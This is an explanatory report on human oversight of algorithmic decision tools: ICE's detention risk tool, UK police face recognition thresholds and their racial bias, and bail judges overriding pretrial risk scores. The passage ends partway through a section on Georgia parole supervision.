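In January 2017 President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of releasing some people while they await their deportation cases. ICE altered the tool on 5 June, and a Reuters investigation revealed the change a year later. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, as saying it removed the release recommendation "to better align" ICE's processes with the order. An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the tool.

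In its explanation, the department described a policy of releasing fewer people and did not claim that the old recommendations had been wrong about who would flee or offend. ICE carried out the policy by changing a risk tool, which still rated some people low for both danger and flight but could no longer recommend releasing them. The same update also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

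Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect of the new software by comparing decisions made shortly before and shortly after 5 June. The people ICE processed in those two periods should have been similar, so the software is the most likely cause of any sudden change. Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

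After the tool stopped recommending release, officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often. If they had been assessing each person independently, their overrides should have risen sharply, because the tool now recommended detention for people it would previously have referred or released. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, so a review meant to be a second check on the tool removed some of the officers' corrections.

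A made-up example shows how releases can halve even when reviewers override more detention recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 700 of 1,000 people, refers 240 to a supervisor and recommends release for 60. Reviewers release 2 percent of those recommended for detention, a quarter of those referred and 40 percent of those recommended for release, for a total of 98. After an update, the tool recommends detention for 920 and refers 80. Reviewers now release 3 percent of those recommended for detention and still release a quarter of those referred, but the total falls to about 48. Fewer referrals reduce releases by 40 and the loss of release recommendations reduces them by 24, while the extra overrides add about 14.

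Hausman could not separate the real effects in this way, because the update changed the flight-risk scores as well as the recommendations. The estimate therefore covers the whole update. It leaves out the effects of anything that had already changed by June. The executive order and the enforcement memos that followed it came months earlier, so their early effects are part of the "before" figure. If officers received another instruction on the same day, the estimate would include its effect too, though there is no evidence of one.

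The study's design also cannot show why officers complied. They may have trusted the tool, or they may have taken the change as an order from management. Hausman leans towards the second explanation because ICE officers answer to their supervisors, whereas bail judges are independent and override detention recommendations much more often. The study does not establish how many of the additional detainees would have fled or offended.

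It is unknown whether the change affected some nationalities or ethnic groups more than others. Koulish and Evans argue that the tool failed to remove racial bias from immigration enforcement, but Hausman's study could not test for selective adherence or unequal effects because its data do not include race or nationality.

### Did the officers or the software decide?

The studies of ICE's records put more of the responsibility on the staff. Koulish and Evans describe officers as having subverted a reform meant to limit detention. The strongest evidence is that, according to Hausman, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations before June 2017 but almost none of its detention recommendations. In their New York report, Koulish and Evans found that the override rate in cases with a low danger rating rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in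 May. ICE then removed the release recommendation. On this account, staff had begun to move away from release before ICE changed the software.

Both accounts can be true. Releases halved after the tool stopped recommending release, so some officers must have been letting people go at least partly because the tool recommended it or sent the case to a supervisor. But the officers' low override rate afterwards is weak evidence of automation bias, because many of them agreed with detention.

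Hausman's court declaration includes more detailed figures from the New York records on the people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk.

| Year | People rated low on both | Tool: detain | Tool: release | Tool: ask supervisor | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 95 | 56 | 0 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 96 | 234 | 1 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 44 | 79 | 1 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 31 | 82 | 0 | 58% |
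| 2017 | 244 | 24 | 148 | 72 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 19 | 0 | 144 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 8 | 0 | 62 | 96% |

In 2015 the tool recommended release for 79 low-risk people in New York and ICE released only 29 of them, so staff there were rejecting most release recommendations two years before the tool stopped making them. After that change, the tool seldom recommended detention for low-risk people. In 2018 and 2019 it referred 206 of 233 to a supervisor, and ICE detained 225 of the 233, or 97 percent, without bond. The Intercept mistakenly reported the 97 percent as the rate at which the algorithm had recommended detention. Supervisors made most of these decisions with no recommendation to follow, though they may have taken the removal of the release option as a sign of what their managers wanted.

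Nationally, the update made detention the default for most people, and officers kept it. For the lowest-risk people in New York, the update moved the decision to supervisors, who almost always chose detention.

### The New York lawsuits

In July 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for its records on the tool. The NYCLU says it heard almost nothing for months, and it sued in December. In February 2020, the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, filed a class action against ICE's New York office based on the records the NYCLU had obtained.

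Federal courts may not review ICE's discretionary decisions about individual detainees, so the plaintiffs had to show that a general policy had replaced the case-by-case decisions that the regulations require. ICE denied having a "no-release policy". A deputy director of the New York office declared that staff considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges.

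In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), federal judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. The share of people whom the office released, with or without bond, had dropped from over 30 percent to around 2 percent. High arrest figures for people with criminal records could explain the drop only if those figures had also jumped around 2017, which ICE did not claim. The government also pointed out that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors, but Hellerstein replied that this did not explain why so many more people were being denied release.

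An individual decision can still end in detention. Jose Velesaca, one of the two men who brought the case, had two convictions for drink-driving, and an immigration judge refused him bond after a hearing. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, about 40 percent of ICE detainees won release on bond at such hearings, but people often waited weeks or months for one.

Hellerstein barred the New York office from applying release practices stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. The tool had already lost its bond option by then, so the order does not seem to have required ICE to restore that option. Later in 2020 the plaintiffs returned to court. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, they said an ICE official had admitted that the agency was still using the altered tool. They also said the 2017 update had classed long-standing residents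 as high risks.

The parties settled in 2022, but ICE still denied ever having a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The settlement requires ICE's New York officers to consider release in every case it covers, record their assessment of each person, and consider what the person can afford when setting a bond. ICE must also send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

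Those lawyers went back to court in March 2025. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025), they said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody from January 2024 to February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent. That rate implies only about 500 cases, far fewer than in 2018. President Biden was in office for more than twelve of those fourteen months, so a change of president had not restored releases in New York. A federal judge has since ordered ICE to agree on a compliance plan, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The order also extends court monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

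ICE has since expanded detention well beyond the level of the first Trump administration. It held 65,765 people on 11 July 2026, according to Evident Media's *ICE Detention Database* (2026), compared with about 45,000 in October 2018. About 71 percent of those held in July 2026 had no criminal conviction, although some may have been facing charges. These statistics do not include risk ratings or recommendations. It is unclear whether the tool can recommend release again, or how much weight officers now give it.

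## Face recognition searches by British police

In 2024 Britain's police chiefs had a choice much like ICE's. Every force searched for suspects with the same face recognition software, and the chiefs could change the results for all of them by moving one threshold. They raised it because the software was too often suggesting the wrong person, especially in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Officers complained that they were getting fewer suspects, and a month later the chiefs lowered it again.

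### From a picture to an arrest

The Police National Database, which forces across the UK share, includes about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Officers have been able to search these by face since 2013. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that they ran 3,360 searches in 2014 and, after a software upgrade, 85,000 in 2022. They now run around 25,000 a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

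A search begins with a *probe image*, a picture of someone police want to identify, usually from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media post. An investigator decides whether to ask for a search and which picture to send. In the year to March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 requests while several made fewer than 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The choice of picture affects the result. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition* reports that officers have uploaded blurred photographs and frames with several faces. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had also searched with composites, the modern version of a police sketch. One of the academics behind the composite system said the recognition rates were very poor.

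A trained operator then runs the search. The software, from the German company Cognitec, scores each custody image for similarity to the probe image and returns a *candidate list* of the highest-scoring faces. The list's two settings are the maximum number of candidates and the score that a face must exceed to appear. If the software cannot find the eyes in a picture, the operator can mark them by hand and search again.

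The operator decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe image and, if so, passes the match to the investigating officer. That officer must compare the pictures again and look for other evidence before deciding whether to make an arrest. Two people therefore check each match, a safeguard the EU's AI Act also adopts. The Home Office classes a match as intelligence (a lead to follow up), not as evidence.

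Police decisions about whom to arrest and whose photographs to keep determine whose faces a search can find. In 2012 a judge ruled that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. In 2021 the biometrics commissioner, an independent watchdog, found that forces were still keeping the vast majority of custody images indefinitely. Someone arrested by mistake years ago can therefore turn up as a suspect in a new search.

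### How the threshold controls the gap between groups

The Home Office commissioned tests of the software from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Police chiefs learned the results in September 2024, and the public learned them in December 2025.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used formal portraits, phone pictures and selfies of 401 people from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. The testers added about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white groups. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the person in the probe image, and the testers checked whether the software found it. In another 3,914, the database held no photograph of that person, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.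 The *false positive rate* is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate.

With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person isn't in the database. The table gives the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
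|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong candidate in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Nearly all the errors for Black people came from searches for Black women, whose rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent (the standard error is 2.6 points), but even 5 percent is far above the 0.1 percent for white women.

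The threshold matters because the software tends to give a stranger's face a higher score when the probe image shows a Black woman than when it shows a white man. In the tests, no stranger of any group scored above 0.90, so at that threshold there was no gap in false matches between groups. Lowering the threshold first lets in the highest-scoring strangers, who come mostly from searches for Black and Asian people.

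Suppose police search for 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people who are not in the database. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returns a wrong candidate in about six searches for Black people and none for white people. At 0.80 it does so in 55 and fewer than one, and at 0.70 in 510 and 116. The ratio between the groups falls from about 140 at 0.80 to about four at 0.70, but the difference grows from 55 searches to 394, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many more innocent people a lower threshold puts on a list.

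These wrong candidates are people in the database, and most belong to the same group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory estimated the makeup of these candidates if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Asian men, who make up about 7 percent of the arrests in its data, would be 27 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men, who make up 69 percent of the arrests, would be 29 percent. The shares in practice will differ because the real database, unlike the test database, does not hold equal numbers from each group. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so many more strangers could score above any threshold.

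At a threshold of 0.90, the software missed about 8 percent of the people who were in the database. It found 98 percent of Asian people, 91 percent of white people and 87 percent of Black people. At 0.85 it found 97 percent of people overall, with very few false positives, which would make 0.85 an easy choice if police pictures were as good as the laboratory's.

### Why police chiefs reversed the change

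After the laboratory's warning, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used the council's documents to show that the share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they had fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month. But Biometric Update, drawing on a later inspection, places both the announcement and the reversal in November 2024.

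The police had reasonable arguments for the lower setting. Security camera footage is often much worse than the laboratory's pictures, so a genuine match may score too low to pass a high threshold. The laboratory also noted that a threshold may need adjusting to the quality of the pictures. A missed match may leave a burglar or rapist unidentified, whereas a wrong candidate does little harm if the operator rejects it. The council accepted in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database.

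The fall from 56 to 14 percent does not show how many good leads the police lost. Some of the missing candidates must have been strangers, since the aim of the change was to remove them. To find out how many were correct matches, forces would have had to follow the matches through to charges or convictions. The later inspection found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. ICE had judged its tool by how often staff overrode it. The police made a similar mistake when they judged theirs by how many searches returned a candidate. That number rises whenever the threshold falls, even if every extra candidate is wrong.

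The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office has disclosed that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups are large.

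Nobody told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences by race. By August 2026 the Home Office and police chiefs had responded with staff training, oversight reporting and equality assessments, according to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*. The regulator reserved the right to take further action.

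### Can people spot a wrong match?

The case for the lower threshold depends on officers rejecting incorrect matches. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reviews earlier research showing that people are generally poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and do worse with faces from racial groups they have less experience of. The software returns incorrect matches most often for Black women, so an operator who has known few Black women may struggle most with the most frequent errors. The search also makes the task harder by selecting the people who look most like the suspect from millions of photographs.

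Experiments suggest that a computer's answer affects what people think they see, an effect known as automation bias. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, while a label on the screen gave an answer that was usually right. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong, even though they could see both photographs.

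How a system presents its answer also matters. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners the results of a real, highly accurate system. People who saw only a yes-or-no answer were as accurate as people who saw a similarity score, but they leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs of faces. A police investigator who is told only that the operator has found a match is in a similar position.

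Human checking can make a good system's results less accurate. The system in that study was right about every pair of faces, and no participant equalled it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) describes earlier experiments by the same researchers in which people helped by a simulated system were, on average, less accurate than the system alone. They overturned correct answers, failed to correct wrong ones, or both. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to look at each pair, and found that they relied more on the system when they had less time.

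These participants compared one pair of faces at a time, as passport officers do, so the results may not apply exactly to police operators working through a list of candidates. A tendency to say "match" is probably more dangerous with a list, because a list contains at most one right person and may contain none, whereas nine in ten pairs in the London experiments showed the same person.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* cites work by Dowsett and colleagues, who found that people matched faces more accurately in pairs, but the improvement was smaller than it would have been if the two had made their mistakes independently. In police searches, the second reviewer sees a match that a trained colleague has already confirmed, so the two are especially likely to make the same mistake.

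### What officers do with a match

In November 2025 the home secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use face recognition searches. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and reported in November 2026. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the searches a potentially valuable tool that gives officers results in seconds and reduces the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media.

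But some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately as a result. Less experienced investigators understood the software's limits least and, according to Biometric Update, were more likely to request searches.

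The Home Office also surveyed 779 users of the database, about 13 percent of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third were wrong or unsure about this. Because so few answered, the figures for all eligible users could be better or worse.

Audits might catch such mistakes, but most forces were not doing them properly. Each force must audit 1 percent of its face search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 had sent in incomplete information or nothing. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that poor records also mean people can become suspects without any documented reason.

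The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, shows why this is difficult. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police came to his Southampton home in January 2026 and arrested him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he had never been. Thames Valley Police had searched the database with footage of the burglar, and the software had returned Choudhury's custody photograph. He was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out.

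Both men were of South Asian heritage and had curly hair. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2am. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they knew he was not the suspect once they had compared the pictures.

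Thames Valley Police admitted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied that it was unlawful, saying that the investigating officers had first made their own visual assessment. This is a weak defence of the safeguard, because if the officers did compare the pictures themselves, the human check failed. Choudhury suspected that they had seen only "a brown person with curly hair", which would be selective adherence, but a single arrest cannot establish that. Without his similarity score, nobody outside the police can tell whether a higher threshold would have kept him off the list. He is suing for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

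The score is public in another case, which involved South Wales Police's own system. The software ranked a Black man 32nd on its list with a score of 37.3 percent, below the 70 percent considered reasonable. The operator picked him out anyway, and police held him for about 13 hours. His solicitor asked to see the picture and realised at once that it showed someone else. The force agreed to pay damages in November 2025, according to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*. A threshold that removed low scores from the list would have protected him however careless the operator was.

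### The replacement software

The tests used an old version of the software. The database runs version 5.5, and the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that upgrades since 5.5 have significantly reduced bias. Instead of upgrading, the Home Office bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, and had the laboratory test it.

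The Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm early in 2026. In November 2026 police were still trialling it, and the inspectorate recommended that a new national system be running by December 2027. The Home Office says police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Someone will therefore still have to choose the threshold, and forces that want more leads will have a reason to ask for a lower one.

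## Bail judges who override risk scores

Anyone studying whether judges improve on the risk scores they override has to work around missing data, because a court that keeps a defendant in jail never finds out what that person would have done if released. Police, by contrast, can in principle follow up a face recognition match and find out whether it was right.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

Pretrial risk scores predict what researchers call *misconduct*, a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Kentucky's score from 2011 to 2013 came from a checklist of 12 questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides*. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. A past failure to appear, a misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a verified local address each added two. A defendant with only these four scored 13, which Kentucky called "moderate" risk. If the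 pretrial officer also could not verify a means of support, the score rose to 14 and the label became "high". Officers told judges the label over the phone, but not the score, and judges decided within minutes.

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If the judge had released him and he had committed a crime, the mistake would have been public. If he would have stayed out of trouble and come to court, jailing him was also a mistake, but nobody can observe that mistake. McKay suggests that this imbalance may make judges harsher.

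The same imbalance makes it hard to grade judges by checking how the people they detained would have behaved, because outcomes exist only for the people they released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem* (a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case). Released defendants with the same score are a poor substitute, because judges had some reason for detaining one and not the other. If a judge is good at spotting dangerous people, the released defendants will be safer on average than the whole group, and a tool that would have released everybody will look better than it is.

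*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows that the estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends heavily on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is unobserved. The share could be up to 98 percent if every detained defendant in the data would have behaved well, and could be zero if every one would have offended.

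### Comparing judges of differing leniency

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from one to six, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores six for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases. Judges may depart from the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12 percent of the people the tool recommended for release and released 54 percent of those it recommended for detention.

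Out of 100 defendants, the tool recommends releasing 84 and detaining 16. Judges detain about ten of the 84 and release about nine of the 16. They release about 83 people in total, almost as many as the tool recommends, but they override its recommendation for nearly one defendant in five.

State law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so what counts as a better decision is fairly clear. Comparing their decisions with the algorithm's takes four steps.

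1. Hold the release rate fixed. A judge who releases 75 percent of defendants competes with an algorithm that releases the 75 percent with the lowest scores. Judges who are simply stricter than the tool, but rank people in the same order, will match it. Any difference must come from ranking people differently.
2. Use the luck of the rota. Which judge a defendant gets depends on the shift, so all the judges on comparable shifts see much the same mix of people. Lenient and strict judges have in effect made different choices about the same group.
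3. Extend the line. Take everybody below a certain score. Suppose judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of them see misconduct rates of 11, 12 and 13 percent among those released. Continuing the line to 100 percent gives 14 percent, an estimate of what would happen if everybody below that score went home. Releasing everybody below a score is just what the algorithm would do.
4. Repeat this for other scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and set each judge against it. If the algorithm's figure is 14 percent and a judge with the same release rate has 16, the judge's overrides have raised misconduct by two points.

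The third step matters most, because no data exist at the end of the line. A straight line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants, while a more flexible curve gives 13.5 percent. The main result holds under other methods, though. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and placed limits on what the remaining defendants could have done, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

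The main estimate in "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" is that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of six points. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

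Judges even did slightly worse than a policy of releasing everybody, measured by the misconduct rate among released defendants. That rate was 15.9 percent under the judges' decisions, against an estimated 14.7 percent if all defendants were released, so the people they detained were, on average, a little safer than those they let go. Releasing everybody would still increase the total number of defendants who commit misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 of every 100, but 17 more would be free while awaiting trial.

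The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. This was not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half fairly well (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise). The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer by the test in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull), under which a judge discriminates if white and Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct have different chances of release. When this test was applied to white and non-white defendants, about a third of judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm alone, though even the better judges did not close it.

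The city's bail procedure limits how well these results apply elsewhere. Judges there usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took under five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who questions defendants and hears from both sides has more information to add to a score, and might do better relative to it.

### What separates the better judges

Angelova and colleagues looked for differences among the judges by dividing them into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. The second group must include some judges who did not actually beat the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to separate them accurately. If anything, this should make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

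Most of the obvious explanations do not account for the difference between the two groups. Both overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar scores. Years of experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not predict which judges were in the stronger group. (In a million Wisconsin criminal cases from 2005 to 2017, by contrast, more experienced judges were more willing to jail defendants with a high predicted risk of reoffending.) The only background that did predict it was police work. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, perhaps because police work trains people to decide fast. With 62 judges, though, this result could depend on a handful of people.

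The stronger and weaker judges also used the facts behind the score, such as past arrests and probation, in almost the same way, but they differed on the other facts in the report. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts are only weakly related to risk. They were more lenient than the stronger judges towards people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning from the pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim, although these facts do predict misconduct.

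Weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The report did not cover defendants' finances, so a judge who set bail at $5,000 had to guess whether the defendant would be released or jailed. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

The study also tested how judges react to seeing a defendant who was arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge made that release decision, and it has no bearing on anyone else's case. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. The drop did not noticeably reduce misconduct among the people released, and the rate was back to normal within about four shifts.

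### A recommendation as cover

This reaction could be poor reasoning. It could also be, as Albright (2025) suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that a shocking case makes leniency more dangerous for the judge. Albright's own evidence comes from a change in Kentucky law.

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk label before the change, and they could override the new recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". If recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction, the change should have had no effect, since the prediction was already available. If they matter because a judge can point to them when a release goes wrong, judges should have become more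 lenient, but only toward low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Data on about 131,000 cases fit the second account. Release without money bail rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

Albright then compared defendants with a score of 13, who got the recommendation, to those with a score of 14, who did not. After the change, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to people just below this border than to those just above it. Before the change the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which reflects the label and the larger share of people with felony convictions above the border. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent relative to the 16 percent release rate among people with a score of 14.

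The law also required judges to consider the label, which some had probably ignored until then. Albright estimates that judges had used the label in about 80 percent of the earlier cases. After accounting for the rest, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Hausman could not isolate the effect of the recommendations at ICE because its update changed the scores and the recommendations together.

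The effect on release was much smaller. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom Kentucky released before trial on any terms rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, and the society connects this gap to the way the state selects its judges. Many of the defendants whom judges now spared money bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

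### Kentucky's racial gap

Albright's earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), examined overrides by race. The Intercept (2020) reports that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist who has also studied the Kentucky reform, told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones, which would be selective adherence.

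A later analysis points to a different cause. In an earlier version of *Hidden Effects*, Albright (2024) compared Black and white defendants with identical scores and found that Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected the recommendation to give them less protection from political criticism in more racially mixed places. This result deserves less confidence than the main finding because the 2025 version no longer includes it in the abstract or introduction.

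A racial gap in release rates can arise even when each judge releases Black and white defendants at the same rate. In a made-up example, Judge A sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants and releases half of each group without money bail. Judge B sees 500 of each and releases 30 percent of each group. Together they release 43 percent of the white defendants and 33 percent of the Black defendants. Retraining individual judges to ignore race would leave this gap in place, while getting all judges to follow the recommendation equally often would close it. The gap may still be unjust, and B's strictness may be related to race, but statewide figures by race cannot show either.

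### Sentencing in Virginia and a trial in Wisconsin

Judges are supposed to consider only risk when setting bail, but in sentencing they also weigh how much punishment a person deserves, which makes it harder to call an override a mistake. Virginia added a risk score to its felony sentencing in the early 2000s, and Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after. They found that judges responded to the score by giving high scorers longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seem to have used the score less over time.

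Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient to young defendants whatever their score. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises the score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed the tool completely, the largest change would have been more imprisonment of people under 23.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial gaps in sentencing statewide. But in the courts that seemed to use it most, Black defendants' sentences rose relative to those of other defendants, and full compliance might have widened the gap slightly. Overrides protected young defendants, but they also added a racial gap that did not come from the score, because judges who departed from it tended to be harsher on Black defendants.

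The strongest test of a risk score's effect is to show it to judges only in randomly chosen cases. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment. In early data on about 1,900 cases, seeing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions, racial differences in those decisions, or what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-scoring men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

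The score had little effect in this trial even though judges followed it 70 percent of the time. Most defendants are plainly low risk, so judges would usually have made the recommended decision without the score. Agreement with a tool is therefore poor evidence of its influence, which can be measured only by comparing decisions made with and without it.

Risk scores had a larger effect in a large Texas county, where *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025) compared defendants who entered the system shortly before and after the court introduced a score. Release without financial bail rose by 4.5 to 7.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 7 to 10 percent, mostly among poorer defendants. Violent offending before trial did not rise meaningfully.

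### Parole officers in Georgia

Overrides may look better when the decision is how closely to supervise someone. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises parolees. The agency's tool scores each person from one to ten and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, but the officer may choose a different level. The study focuses on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff between levels. The table shows the share arrested again within three years.

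| Recommended supervision | Officer agreed | Officer chose stricter | Officer chose more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

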